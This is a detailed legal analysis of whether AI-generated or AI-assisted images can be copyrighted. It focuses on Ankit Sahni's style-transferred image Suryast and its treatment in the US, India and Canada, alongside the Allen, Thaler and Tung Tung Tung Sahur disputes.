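The engraver in that example made the accidental line by moving a tool in his own hand, whereas Allen did not work on the picture directly until Midjourney had finished it. But he has a point about photography, because a street photographer who catches an unplanned gesture did not design it either. The difference is that the photographer made other choices, such as where to stand and when to press the shutter.

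The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting Allen on 3 September 2025. Lee's blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, argued that any minimally creative selection should count, whatever means the person used. That test would favor Allen, who chose from hundreds of sets of pictures.

### The government's answer

The government replied on 16 January 2026 and asked the judge to rule for the Office instead. It argues that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney turned them into a picture. It repeats the Office's comparison of Allen to a client who commissions a painting, and adds that a client does not become the author by rejecting several attempts before accepting one.

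The number of prompts makes no difference on this view. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court rejected the theory that hard work earns a copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office adds that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. Allen could learn from earlier results and reword his next prompt, but the government treats this as effort rather than control over the picture.

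Its lawyers also cite Midjourney's instructions, in which the company advises users to keep prompts short and simple and warns that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. Midjourney also tells users that anything they leave out "will be randomized".

One example in the instructions is the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve pictures of green ceramic owls that differed in shape, eyes and shade. In another example, from the Office's correspondence about an AI-illustrated comic book, a request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four rabbits, several with their ears up and at least one that looked unhappy. The government says that if the same words can produce such different pictures, the person who wrote them did not determine what the pictures look like.

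These examples are persuasive about short prompts but are weaker evidence about Allen's, which may have been far more detailed. The Office never saw his prompts because he kept them secret, so he has little basis to complain about this gap in the evidence. The government responds that even a detailed prompt could not completely describe so complex a picture. Allen had not claimed, for instance, to have specified the number of people or the position of the lights.

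The government uses the variation in output to show how much of the picture came from the program, but it does not say that randomness alone rules out copyright. If RAGHAV gives the same output for the same inputs, the argument from variation applies poorly to Suryast, as does the Office's comparison with dice.

Another case cited in the government's brief could weaken Sahni's comparison of his photograph to a sketch. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a builder was not an author of architectural drawings, even though he had given the draftsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. Sahni can answer that the builder's sketch conveyed little more than an idea, while his own photograph was detailed enough to have its own copyright and much of its composition is visible in Suryast.

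According to the brief, an author may also direct someone else to do the physical work, as in the *Andrien* case about printed maps. But the other person's part must be "rote or mechanical transcription" without "highly technical enhancement". Neural style transfer may be mechanical in that it follows fixed arithmetic, but few people would call it transcription.

### What a ruling for or against Allen would settle

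The government says Allen's problem is "of his own making", because he probably could have registered the picture if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image. It points to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova. The Copyright Office cancelled the original registration after learning that Midjourney had produced the pictures, then issued a new one for Kashtanova's text and for the selection and arrangement of the text and pictures. The Ninth Circuit treated *The Urantia Book* in a similar way.

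The judge cannot easily use the disclaimer to avoid the question of authorship. Allen had to disclaim the Midjourney image only if he was not its author, so the judge must first decide whether his prompts made him the author, or at least whether the Office could reasonably find that they did not. The government favours the second approach, which would produce a narrower ruling. It argues that courts should still defer to an agency that applies a settled legal standard to particular facts.

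Even a broad ruling against Allen might have little bearing on newer programs. The government notes in its brief that the case does not concern AI models released since early 2025, which let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. A user who can say "move the lamp to the left" and keep everything else has more control than Allen had in 2022. Sahni's program is older than Allen's and the newer ones and offered fewer controls, but it started from his own picture.

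The dispute over the remedy could also matter in Los Angeles. The government argues that a judge can never order the Office to register a picture, even after finding its refusal unlawful. It cites *Nova Stylings v. Ladd* (1983), a Ninth Circuit decision about a different kind of court order.

Allen filed his last brief on 27 February 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. The case was still pending on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) was published, and no ruling appears to have been reported since. A decision by the Colorado judge would not bind the court in Los Angeles, but both sides would probably cite it first.

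### Who owns Tung Tung Tung Sahur?

A dispute between private companies in California, involving a character called Tung Tung Tung Sahur, raises the question of AI authorship. The character is a wooden drum with a face, human arms and feet, and a baseball bat. It belongs to "Italian brainrot", a group of AI-made internet characters popular with children. Its Indonesian creator, Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, who goes by Noxa, made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts, according to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*.

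GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur* gives some of the prompts Noxa entered into the image generator DALL-E. He began with "draw a pentungan sahur with a face and legs". "Pentungan" is an Indonesian word for the drum, and "sahur" is the meal before dawn during Ramadan. Later prompts included "neighborhood watch post club" and "a patrol pentungan with a single human leg".

The character appeared in *Steal a Brainrot*, a hit Roblox game. Mementum Lab, a French company that represents Noxa, wrote to the game's makers about their use of the character. WNYC describes the letter as a request to negotiate a licence, while Law Society Journal's *who owns brainrot* calls it a cease-and-desist letter. The makers responded by suing Mementum in November 2025, asking the court to rule that Mementum had no copyright to license.

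Their lawyer, Aaron Moss, also writes the blog Copyright Lately, which called Sahni's case more interesting than Thaler's. In GamesBeat's *Who owns brainrot?*, he says that no court has disagreed with the Office's position that AI output needs enough human authorship for copyright. That is accurate, but courts have had few chances to disagree. In the only appeals court ruling on an AI-made picture, the applicant had disclaimed any creative part in making it.

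Mementum's lawyer, Steven Stein, argues that the small amount of work Noxa did doesn't rule out copyright, since a drawing made in 30 seconds can have it. He is right that a quick drawing can qualify, but the person drawing it makes every line, and the Office would say that DALL-E made the lines of the drum. Mark McKenna, a law professor at UCLA, told WNYC that the character might still qualify for copyright because the standard of originality is low. He would not predict how many prompts a person would need.

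The court may never answer the question. In April 2026, Mementum filed a trademark counterclaim. Trademark rights depend on how a company uses a character in business rather than on who created it. In June, Mementum promised not to sue the game's makers for copyright infringement over specified uses of the characters, and asked the judge to dismiss their copyright claim as moot. Moss told GamesBeat that Mementum was trying to avoid a ruling that would "essentially neuter their business".

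A promise not to sue can end a dispute. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a court could no longer decide whether a Nike trademark was valid, because Nike had promised not to enforce it against a competitor's existing shoes or similar designs. The promise was broad enough that Nike could not realistically sue again. Mementum's promise covers only specified uses, so the game's makers can argue that it does not protect them if, for example, they put the characters in a film.

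The judge scheduled a hearing for 23 September 2026 on which claims could continue, but the outcome does not appear to have been reported. Mementum has not tried to register the character in the United States, so there is no Copyright Office refusal to review. If the copyright claim survives, the judge would therefore decide independently whether Noxa's prompts made him an author.

Noxa's claim is closer to Allen's than to Sahni's, since Noxa and Allen both started with words. The three pictures whose applicants sued after the Office refused registration differ more in what the person contributed.

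| Case | Human input | Claim made to the Office | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler | None that he claimed in his application | The machine was the author, and he owned the copyright | Lost in two courts; the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 |
| Allen | At least 624 prompts, a choice among the results, and Photoshop edits | He was the sole author of the whole picture, with no disclaimer | Both sides have asked for judgment; no ruling reported |
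| Sahni | A photograph, a choice of painting and a strength setting, with no later edits | He and RAGHAV were the authors, later changed to him alone, with no disclaimer | The company sued on 8 May 2026; no ruling reported |

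## Did Sahni's choices make him the author of the image?

Sahni has a good claim to be the author of Suryast's composition, which comes from his photograph, but a poor claim to the image's colours and brush strokes. His lawyers have argued for the whole picture at once, though most of their arguments support his claim to the composition much better.

### The camera

Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, photographed Oscar Wilde around January 1882. A lithography company, Burrow-Giles, copied the portrait and sold or offered for sale 85,000 prints. Sarony sued and won $610. The company then told the Supreme Court that Congress could not give copyright to photographs, because a camera only reproduces what is in front of it and the result has no author.

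The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), defining an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin." It relied on the trial court's findings that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

The company had also argued that ordinary photography was a manual operation with no room for originality. The justices said that might be true, but "on the question as thus stated we decide nothing". Later judges were more willing to find originality in photographs. Learned Hand wrote in 1921 that even the simplest photograph is affected by its author's personal influence. Sahni could not arrange the sunset he photographed, but he chose where to stand, when to take the picture and how to frame it. Those choices are normally enough to make someone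 the author of a photograph.

So *Burrow-Giles* helps Sahni with the base photo. He also wants to treat RAGHAV as a kind of camera, as Allen does with Midjourney in the Colorado case (Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* summarises Allen's motion as equating the two). The comparison has some merit. The lens and the chemicals, rather than Sarony, put the tones on the plate. And part of what the courts credited him with, "suggesting and evoking the desired expression", was a request that his sitter carried out.

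It also doesn't matter that RAGHAV is quick and easy to use. A passage printed with the lower court's decision, *Sarony v. Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co*, describes a hypothetical painter who finds a way to put a picture on canvas with one stroke, "just as he conceived it". The painter would still be the author, because authorship depends on the conception.

But the painter in that passage already has the picture in mind. Sahni had the layout in mind, because he had photographed it, and he had a general idea of the look, but he did not conceive the particular swirls. The tones in a photograph also follow from the scene, so if Sarony had moved a curtain, the shadow would have moved with it. The strokes in Suryast's sky depend on Sahni's photograph too, but their form comes from the style of a painting he did not paint and from a network someone else trained.

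The justices also discussed an English case, *Nottage v. Jackson* (1883), in which a London photography business sent an employee to photograph the Australian cricket team. The judges had to decide whether the owners or the employee was the author, and chose the employee. One judge, Brett, described the author as the person who is "the effective cause" of the picture. Sahni fits that phrase fairly well, as no other person caused Suryast to exist. But the English judges had to choose which person was the author. In Sahni's case, the alternative is that part of the picture has no author, which *Nottage* does not rule out.

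The comparison with a camera therefore holds only for the image's layout. To count as the author of the brushstrokes, Sahni would need to show that he had a more definite conception of them than "like Van Gogh".

### The filter

Photographers often use presets, which are saved groups of adjustments that change a picture's colours and contrast with one click. *Copyright Office denies copyright to AI stylized work based on photograph*, a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, asks whether a photographer who applies one in Adobe Lightroom would lose her copyright. The post suggests that the Office probably does not mean to go that far, but that the preset is hard to distinguish from RAGHAV.

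The photographer keeps her copyright in the original photograph. Someone who copies the altered version normally copies her composition too, which infringes that copyright. But she usually does not gain a second copyright in whatever the preset changed.

The Ninth Circuit considered a similar question in *ABS Entertainment v. CBS* (2018). CBS argued that remastered versions of old songs were new works with their own federal copyright, because sound engineers had made artistic decisions about loudness, balance and tone. The court was sceptical, reasoning that a remaster is probably just a copy if it keeps the same sounds in the same order and does not change their character, even if the engineer was highly skilled. The judges compared remastering with photography and read the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sarony* decision as protecting a photograph to the extent of the photographer's own decisions.

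On this view, Sahni cannot get copyright in the Van Gogh look by arguing that RAGHAV is only a filter. Choosing how strongly to apply a filter adds too little for a new copyright, as the Review Board said in its fallback argument. If RAGHAV does more than a filter does, someone or something other than Sahni supplied the rest.

The filter argument supports a better claim, which the Board did not really answer. When a photographer submits an edited picture, the Office normally treats it as her photograph and doesn't ask her to deposit the unedited file. So if RAGHAV is a filter, Sahni can say that Suryast is his photograph in edited form, and that he should be able to register it because of what he did with his camera. The Board's footnote about filters addresses only the choice of filter strength, not the original photograph.

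How much the edit changed the picture then matters. Masutani imagines Sahni choosing a strength of 1 on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The result would look almost exactly like the photograph, and it would be odd to deny that he was its author. The AI's contribution might even be too small to need a disclaimer. Suryast is at or near the other end of the scale. ChatGPT Is Eating the World suggests Sahni may have used "too much stylization", and that the Office might have accepted a picture that kept more of the original.

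That is probably a fair description of how an examiner would react, but it would be a poor legal rule, because nobody has said how much style is too much. Sahni's composition gradually becomes harder to see as the style gets heavier, but it does not stop being his at a particular number on the scale. With a heavier style, he can claim less from the photograph and has a larger share of the image to disclaim.

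### The sketch

If the photograph was a sketch for Suryast, as Sahni's lawyer told the Office, everything Sahni did with the camera counts.

The dispute depends on the definition of "created" in section 101. Two clauses of that definition, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, are relevant. The first covers "the portion" of a work that its author has fixed so far, and the second covers separate versions.

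Sahni needs the first clause to apply. A novelist who has saved six chapters has a copyright in those chapters, and they remain part of the book when she finishes it. In the same way, the photograph would be Suryast as it stood after the first stage.

The word "portion" is a problem for Sahni because RAGHAV recalculated every pixel of the photograph, whereas the novelist's chapters are still there at the end. A better comparison is the drawing under an oil painting. Paint may cover every line, but the painter is still considered the author of the whole picture because the drawing's arrangement survives. The photograph's arrangement also largely survives in Suryast.

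The Office has to rely on the second clause. The base photo was a complete picture that Sahni could have printed and sold without using RAGHAV, and Suryast looks very different from it. Sahni's lawyer strengthened this reading by insisting that the two were not substantially similar. Sahni also strengthened it when he told Managing IP that copyright should be available for a work so transformed that it stands on its own, which sounds a lot like a separate version.

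The Board gave a different reason, that Sahni had fixed the photograph separately from Suryast. Separate fixation can't by itself make the photograph a separate work, because the first clause is about authors who fix parts of a work at different times. By the Board's reasoning, the novelist's six chapters would also be a separate work from her book.

A judge will need some other way to tell a stage from a version, and the Act does not provide one. If the test is the author's intention, Sahni can cite his own statement in the record. But he made it in July 2023, after the Office had refused him twice, and anyone could say the same after the fact. The Office has the stronger argument if the test is completeness, because the photograph needed no further work.

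Even if the Office wins that point, it still has to explain why the analysis should exclude a separate photograph. The Board looked only at the new material because that is how it examines derivative works. That rule makes sense when someone adapts another person's novel, or makes small changes to an old work to get fresh protection. Neither concern applies here, because Sahni took the photograph himself, and any copyright in the photograph and in Suryast would end on the same date, 70 years after his death.

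The Office's usual practice also favors him. On its application form, the Office asks applicants to exclude older material that they have already published or registered, that is in the public domain, or that belongs to somebody else. An author who registers the fourth draft of a novel, for example, doesn't have to exclude the first three, even if each draft is technically a separate version. Sahni would have to exclude "The Starry Night" because it is in the public domain, but the Board did not find that the photograph fell into any of the excluded categories.

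*Stormy Weather on a Starry Night*, a post on the Internet and Technology Law blog, asks whether it is fair to filter out a photograph taken only as an interim step, and whether the Office is judging a new medium by the habits of an old one. An argument from fairness alone would not persuade a judge to set the refusal aside. An argument from the Office's treatment of drafts might, because the company could ask why a photograph should count for less than an early chapter.

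This is Sahni's best argument, but it would not make him the author of everything in the picture. The novelist wrote all four drafts. If a program had rewritten the fourth, she could still claim her plot and any of her sentences that remained, but not the sentences the program wrote.

### The choice of Van Gogh

In the complaint, as quoted by PetaPixel, the company lists the picture's colours, broad strokes and curved lines. These are part of Van Gogh's style, which anyone may use. The list shows how Sahni wanted the picture to look, but it doesn't show that he drew them.

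His lawyer answered that the combination matters because Sahni could have chosen so many others. *Feist* gives this argument some support, because the Supreme Court accepted there that a person can be an author by selecting and arranging material she did not create. Section 101 of the Copyright Act treats compilations the same way, provided the selection or arrangement makes the whole an original work.

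However, a choice is not creative just because there were many options. A lottery ticket also has a huge number of possible combinations. In Sahni's favor, the creativity requirement is low and his choice was not random, since he paired two pictures that both had a sky and buildings.

*Satava v. Lowry* (2003) is harder for Sahni to overcome. Richard Satava made glass sculptures of brightly coloured, rounded jellyfish inside a clear outer layer, and sued a rival who made similar ones. The Ninth Circuit said that a combination of unprotected elements qualifies for copyright only if there are enough of them and their selection and arrangement are original enough. Satava lost, although he had made the sculptures himself. The painting and the number Sahni chose are not many elements, and he did not arrange them in the picture.

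Suryast is also not much like a compilation. An anthology contains the poems its editor chose, but of Sahni's inputs, only the photograph is itself recognisable in Suryast. The image has strokes that resemble those in "The Starry Night" but no identifiable piece of the painting, and the strength setting is not visible at all.

CIPPIC, Sahni's opponent in Canada, took a harsher view, arguing that merely providing the inputs was a purely mechanical process, as Tim Boucher reports on his blog. That seems too strong for the photograph and slightly too strong for the painting, though choosing a famous painting from the examples commonly used with such software is close to mechanical.

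Internet and Technology Law raises the question of whether Sahni could have registered the image if he had used one of his own paintings as the style image. The look of the strokes would then at least have a human source. But others are free to copy a style even while its inventor is alive and using it. And if RAGHAV works as described in the research paper it was based on, it reduces a painting to general statistics, so very little of any particular passage of brushwork would survive. I would not expect the Office to treat a resemblance in texture as Sahni's own expression.

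Even if Sahni won the argument that his selections made him an author, he would gain little. His rights would cover the combination of this photograph, this painting and this strength of style transfer. Another person could infringe them only by using his photograph or something very close to it, and the copyright in the photograph already covers that.

### How much control is enough?

Sahni has a stronger claim to authorship than people who type prompts because RAGHAV started from his photograph. A prompt for a house at sunset leaves the program to determine which house appears and from what angle, but Sahni had settled both when he took the picture. The Copyright Alliance notes that in the Office's cat experiment, the program even determined what the cat wore under its robe. Comparable details in Suryast, such as the fence and the angle of the roof, came from the photograph.

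IP & Media Law Updates argues that these facts may make Sahni's case stronger than Allen's, and asks what more the Office could require. Perhaps it could require nothing more for the composition, but Sahni would need to have made decisions about the brushwork, for example by applying different strengths to the sky and the house, repainting part of the sky, or choosing one set of swirls over another.

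RAGHAV's output is probably repeatable, but that is not enough to make its user an author. In *Bridgeman v. Corel* (1999), a New York court considered photographs that reproduced old paintings as exactly as possible. The photographers knew precisely what they would get, but the judge held that the photographs had no copyright because they contained nothing original.

At the other extreme, a court may not treat a result as a person's work if that person had too little control over it. Masutani cites *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), in which a federal appeals court held that two large beds of wildflowers an artist had planted in a Chicago park did not qualify for copyright, partly because the garden owed most of its form to natural forces. The artist had chosen the plants and their positions, which is more than Sahni did with the strokes. But the comparison with a finished image is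 loose, because a garden keeps changing and the court treated that as a separate problem.

A more useful test is what Sahni could have changed on purpose. He controlled the composition in the ordinary sense, since he could have put the house further to the left by moving his phone. He could also influence the strokes, but only by changing much of the picture at once. To make a swirl above the roof curl the other way, he would have had to try another photograph, painting or number and see what happened.

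The Ninth Circuit's leading case on control, *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), fits this distinction. A consultant on Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X* claimed to be a co-author because he had rewritten scenes and directed some of the actors. The court drew on *Burrow-Giles* and looked for the person who had superintended the whole work. The consultant lost because Lee could accept or reject anything he proposed.

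Sahni could argue that he was in Lee's position because he alone decided what went into Suryast and whether to keep it. But a director who dislikes one gesture can ask for another take with a different one. As far as the record shows, Sahni could only accept RAGHAV's picture or run the program again with other inputs.

Sahni's claim to authorship might be stronger if he had built the program. ThePrint says he created RAGHAV, though other accounts credit Gupta. Masutani asks whether someone who designed the model and carefully chose its training images might have enough creative control to be the author of what it adds. He also warns that the companies that develop AI models could then dominate the field.

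The Ninth Circuit considered a related question in *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), about drawings made with software for steel construction. It mentioned the theory that a program's copyright can extend to its output if the program does "the lion's share of the work", but found that the software company had not shown this. The theory is awkward for both sides because it offers a possible human author for RAGHAV's strokes, which the Office says have none, but that author would be whoever wrote the program rather than Sahni. Nobody has made such a claim to Suryast, and general decisions about training would be a weak basis for one because they affect every picture the program makes.

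Some critics think the Office demands too much control. *Dr. Thaler Is Right, in Part*, by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, rejects the idea of a machine as author under current law, but takes seriously Thaler's broader complaint that the Office's conception of human authorship is too narrow. Managing IP's *US Copyright Office's latest AI ruling misses the mark*, a comment on the April 2023 refusal, objects that the Office had said that some AI-assisted works could qualify but not how much human creativity they needed, which left applicants "taking a shot in the dark".

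The Board's later decision did not fix this. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that Sahni made any decisions about the strokes. A lower threshold would help someone who had tried to control the strokes and fallen short, but Sahni has not described trying to do so.

### Does it matter that he named RAGHAV as an author?

Whether Sahni listed RAGHAV as an author should not matter much. US courts require a human author, so he could not make RAGHAV an author by naming it on a form, or become the author of RAGHAV's share by removing the name.

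In *Nottage*, the owners of the photography business lost because they had registered themselves as the authors. Such an error is less likely to defeat a claim in the United States today. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a certificate containing an error remains valid unless the applicant knew the information was wrong and the error would have led the Copyright Office to refuse registration. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that this rule protects applicants who misunderstood the law as well as those who got a fact wrong. Sahni has no certificate to lose, and he tried to correct the form while his claim was pending, but *Unicolors* shows that American law does not treat an applicant's legal mistake as deciding who made a work.

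Sahni's statements about the facts are more damaging. In 2022, he was asked directly who did what, and he said that RAGHAV's contribution was distinct from his own. He is an intellectual property lawyer and this was a considered answer, so it is hard to reconcile with the later claim that the program only did as he directed.

A judge should still read it with some care, because Sahni was testing whether the Office would accept an AI co-author. The description of how the program works is better evidence, because it supports the same conclusion about strokes and colours and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

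Oddly, the 2022 statement helps with a smaller claim. If RAGHAV's part was distinct from Sahni's, that would count against the Office's first objection, which was that it could not tell the two apart.

That objection is a little strange given the rule for human co-authors. Govinfo's text of section 101 defines a "joint work" as one in which two or more authors intend to merge their contributions into "inseparable or interdependent parts" of a whole. Two painters who work over each other's strokes on one canvas normally share the copyright in the whole painting, even though nobody can separate their work. Sahni cannot use that rule because he was the only human involved, and as Internet and Technology Law observes, naming an AI as joint author worked no better than naming it as the only one. But the rule does show that a contribution can count as authorship even when it cannot be separated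 from the rest of the work.

### Which arguments are strongest?

The table ranks Sahni's arguments from strongest to weakest by how likely each is to get him any registration of Suryast.

| Argument | Parts carried over from the photograph | The whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | Strong, because it brings the photograph back into the claim | Weak, because he did not make the later changes |
| Control | Strong for the layout, less so for the clouds | Weak, because he could not direct individual strokes |
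| Camera | Good, mainly as proof that he is the author of the photograph | Weak, because the strokes did not come from a scene he arranged |
| Filter | Fair, if Suryast is an edited photograph | Very weak, because applying a preset adds little or nothing new |
| Selection of inputs | Adds almost nothing | Weak, though it at least concerns the Van Gogh look |

His own earlier statements count heavily against a claim to the whole image and hardly at all against a claim to the composition.

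The company's best arguments concern the photograph, while a claim to the colours and brushwork depends largely on the argument about selection, the weakest of the five. I think a judge who read the record sympathetically could accept that Sahni is an author of Suryast and still reject his claim to all of it.

Some lawyers who do not otherwise think that AI output deserves copyright support a claim to the carried-over parts. In *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025), Barry Sookman finds it unsurprising that the Office denies protection to purely AI-generated material, but he says that protecting outputs that contain perceptible copies of a person's input is consistent with copyright law.

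Sahni should base such a claim on the photograph's arrangement as a whole, to the extent that it is still visible under the strokes. In 2023 his lawyer instead listed features such as the sunset and the clouds as separate signs of his authorship. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), about a photograph of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basket, the Ninth Circuit held that nobody can own an individual element such as a pose or a camera angle, and that copyright protects the way the photographer selected and arranged the elements together. Someone else could therefore photograph a different house at sunset and give it to RAGHAV with "The Starry Night" at the same strength without infringing his copyright.

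## How have India and Canada treated the same image?

India and Canada both registered Suryast with Sahni and RAGHAV as its authors, while the US refused to register it. The two registrations are limited evidence of how either country treats AI authorship, because the Canadian office issued its certificate without seeing the picture and the Indian office moved to undo its registration a year after granting it.

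### The Indian registration

Sahni first applied in India to register two AI-made artworks, naming himself as the owner of both. Managing IP's *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork* reports that the Indian Copyright Office refused the application that listed RAGHAV as the only author. In November 2020 it granted the one for Suryast, which listed Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors. The different results suggest that the Office wanted a human listed as an author, but they don't show that it had considered whether a program can be a co-author.

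Sahni did not publicise the registration at first. He included it in confidential submissions to a parliamentary committee that was studying intellectual property. The committee's report, published on 23 July 2021, recommended reviewing the patent and copyright statutes to deal with AI. Sahni spoke to Managing IP after the report came out. He already expected somebody to challenge his registration in court.

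The Office itself challenged the registration on 25 November 2021, when it sent Sahni a withdrawal notice, according to Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*. The Office asked him to explain RAGHAV's legal status and referred him to the Act's definitions of an author. An examiner could have raised this before granting the registration. Six days later, Sahni applied in the United States and Canada, again listing RAGHAV.

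He answered the Indian notice on 8 December with a 17-page response, arguing that the Registrar of Copyrights had no power to withdraw a registration after granting it. He said India's trade mark and patent statutes expressly let the trade mark and patent offices review their own decisions, while the Copyright Act has no such provision for the Registrar. He thought the Registrar could only ask a High Court to correct the register under section 50 of the Act, and that the Registrar was unlikely to do so.

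### Is the Indian registration still in force?

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mishra (2026), in *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, writes that the Office removed RAGHAV as co-author, leaving Sahni as the sole author. CIPPIC, the clinic challenging the Canadian registration, told the court in 2025 that India had issued a withdrawal notice but that the Indian registration "remains publicly listed".

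CIPPIC's account is more reliable. Its footnote cites only an August 2021 article, which predates the notice, but in July 2025 Sahni's lawyers, Deeth Williams Wall, accepted CIPPIC's description of the background facts, and Sahni would have known if the Registrar had sent him a final decision. Mishra gives no source for the change of authorship, and also says Stephen Thaler's application in India was still awaiting an answer, twelve days after the Registrar had ruled on it.

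Indian practice gives Sahni's procedural argument some support. In 2018 the Indian Copyright Office announced that it had expunged the registration of an artwork called "Nihal Uttam" to comply with a Delhi High Court order. The court has also cancelled a registration dated June 2025, after the government's lawyer did not object. These examples show that courts remove entries, but they do not rule out the Registrar doing so too. Section 49 lets the Registrar correct errors in names and particulars, and he might try to treat RAGHAV's name as such an error.

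India's Copyright Office registered Suryast in 2020 and started to withdraw the registration in 2021. The entry was still on the public register in mid-2025, and no published order shows that the Office completed the withdrawal or amended the authorship. The listing doesn't prove that the registration would survive a challenge.

### India's rule on computer-generated works

India's Copyright Act of 1957 defines the author separately for different kinds of work. The author of a photograph, for example, is the person who takes it. In 1994 Parliament added section 2(d)(vi), which defines the author of a computer-generated work, including an artistic one, as "the person who causes the work to be created".

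Sahni argued in 2021 that "person" could include RAGHAV. India's Copyright Act does not define the word, and the General Clauses Act, which supplies default definitions for Indian statutes, extends it to companies and associations. Singhal replies in *Can the Indian Copyright Act Accommodate Fully Autonomous AI Generated Output?* (2026) that this wider definition still covers only people and bodies with legal personality. Unlike a company, RAGHAV cannot own property or sign contracts.

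The Registrar took the same view on 31 August 2026, when he refused Thaler's application to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", the picture in his US case. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the author. The Registrar held that Thaler had caused the picture to be created because he designed the system, chose how to train it and supplied its inputs. He wrote, "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work."

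That reasoning would help Sahni if he claimed Suryast alone, since he supplied the inputs and ran the program. Gupta could conceivably make a rival claim as the designer of RAGHAV, but Sahni funded the project in which it was built, and Gupta had no part in choosing the photograph or the painting. Sahni therefore more naturally counts as the person who caused this picture to exist.

An author in India must also show that the work is original. The Supreme Court of India set the standard in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak* (2007), borrowing from a Canadian case. The work must involve skill and judgement, and a purely mechanical exercise does not qualify. Singhal argues that this test makes sense only if a court can examine an author's skill and judgement, and that courts therefore cannot apply it to a picture a machine made on its own.

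The Registrar applied the test to the picture instead. Business Standard's *AI Copyright* (2026) reports that he found Thaler's image original because of its arrangement of forms, colours and spatial relationships, and because nothing showed that it copied an earlier work. He treated the question of who the author was as a separate issue. Under this approach, a person could be the author of brush strokes he did not control, as long as he caused the work and the strokes were original.

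Singhal's objection is weaker against Suryast, because a court could examine the choices Sahni made. But if Singhal is right that originality depends on what the author did, Sahni would have much the same problem with the strokes in India as in the United States.

The Registrar refused Thaler's application because Thaler would not unconditionally replace DABUS as the author, and he has appealed. According to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*, the court asked for a response on 26 November 2026 and listed the appeal for March 2027. Sahni is one of Thaler's lawyers, so he is helping to argue for an AI author in Delhi while his company presents him as the author of Suryast in Los Angeles. The contrast is awkward, though a lawyer's argument for a client is not evidence of who authored the lawyer's own picture.

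### The Canadian registration

Canada registered Suryast on 1 December 2021, the day Sahni applied in the United States. The entry, number 1188619, lists Sahni and RAGHAV as authors at the same address. The US Copyright Office took two years to reach its final refusal. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office (CIPO) told CIPPIC that its system generates certificates "instantaneously" for online applications.

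CIPO does not check authorship, ownership or originality, and it does not accept a copy of the work, so Sahni faced no equivalent of the US examiner's questions, which caused him so much trouble. The Canadian certificate showed only that he had entered RAGHAV's name on the form, but several law firms announced that Canada had recognised an AI co-author.

The certificate still has some legal effect. Under section 53(2) of Canada's Copyright Act, courts presume that a registered work has copyright and that the registered owner owns it, until somebody proves otherwise. Sahni's own lawyers, Deeth Williams Wall, told the court that the certificate only raises these presumptions and is not a ruling on the merits of AI-made works.

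### CIPPIC's court challenge

CIPPIC asked CIPO to correct the entry, and CIPO told it to get legal advice. On 8 July 2024, CIPPIC applied to the Federal Court (file T-1717-24) under section 57(4), which lets "any interested person" seek a correction to the register.

The clinic, CIPPIC, may not qualify as an "interested person". HPK (2026), who writes the Canadian blog Excess Copyright, calls the application "apparently unprecedented" and asks whether an interest in the legal question is enough. CIPPIC points out that in 1993 Parliament replaced the narrower phrase "any person aggrieved" with "interested person". It also asks for public interest standing, arguing that no private party has a reason to sue. Sahni takes no position on standing, but the judge could still dismiss the case on that basis and leave the entry unchanged, without ruling on AI authorship.

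If the judge reaches the question of authorship, CIPPIC will argue that the Act assumes a human author. The Act ties the length of copyright to the author's life and refers to the author's citizenship or residence, much as the US Act does. CIPPIC also quotes a 2018 Federal Court of Appeal decision in which the court said that expression "invariably is the product of a human mind". That case was about an electrical safety code, so the judges were not considering machines.

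Sahni's lawyers reply that the Act does not expressly require an author to be an individual. They point to films, where the Act gives rights to a "maker" and does not always tie the length of copyright to a human life. The comparison gives little support for treating RAGHAV as an author, because the Act defines a film's maker as the "person" who arranges for its making, which can include a film company but not a program without legal personality.

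They also argue that the court should review only the Registrar's decision to issue the certificate, and should show the Registrar some deference. That standard is hard to apply to an automated certificate, because no official considered who made Suryast.

CIPPIC mainly asks the court to declare that the image lacks originality and is in the public domain. If the court finds that Suryast has copyright, the clinic wants a ruling that RAGHAV cannot be an author. Sahni mainly asks the court to declare him and RAGHAV co-authors or, if RAGHAV does not qualify, to declare him the sole author. Removing RAGHAV and leaving Sahni on the register would therefore give each side its second choice. Sahni's alternative request is hard to reconcile with the statement in the same brief that he "cannot claim to be the sole author".

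In June 2026, the trade association Music Publishers Canada (2026) received permission to make submissions as an intervener, or outside party. On 15 July it argued that only a human can be an author, but that judges should decide case by case how much skill and judgement a person using AI contributed. That approach could leave Sahni with copyright in what he contributed while removing RAGHAV as an author. There appears to be no ruling yet, and the parties are waiting for a hearing date, according to the clinic's CIPPIC case page.

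### The three systems compared

| | United States | India | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the office examine a claim before registering it? | Yes, including authorship | Yes | No |
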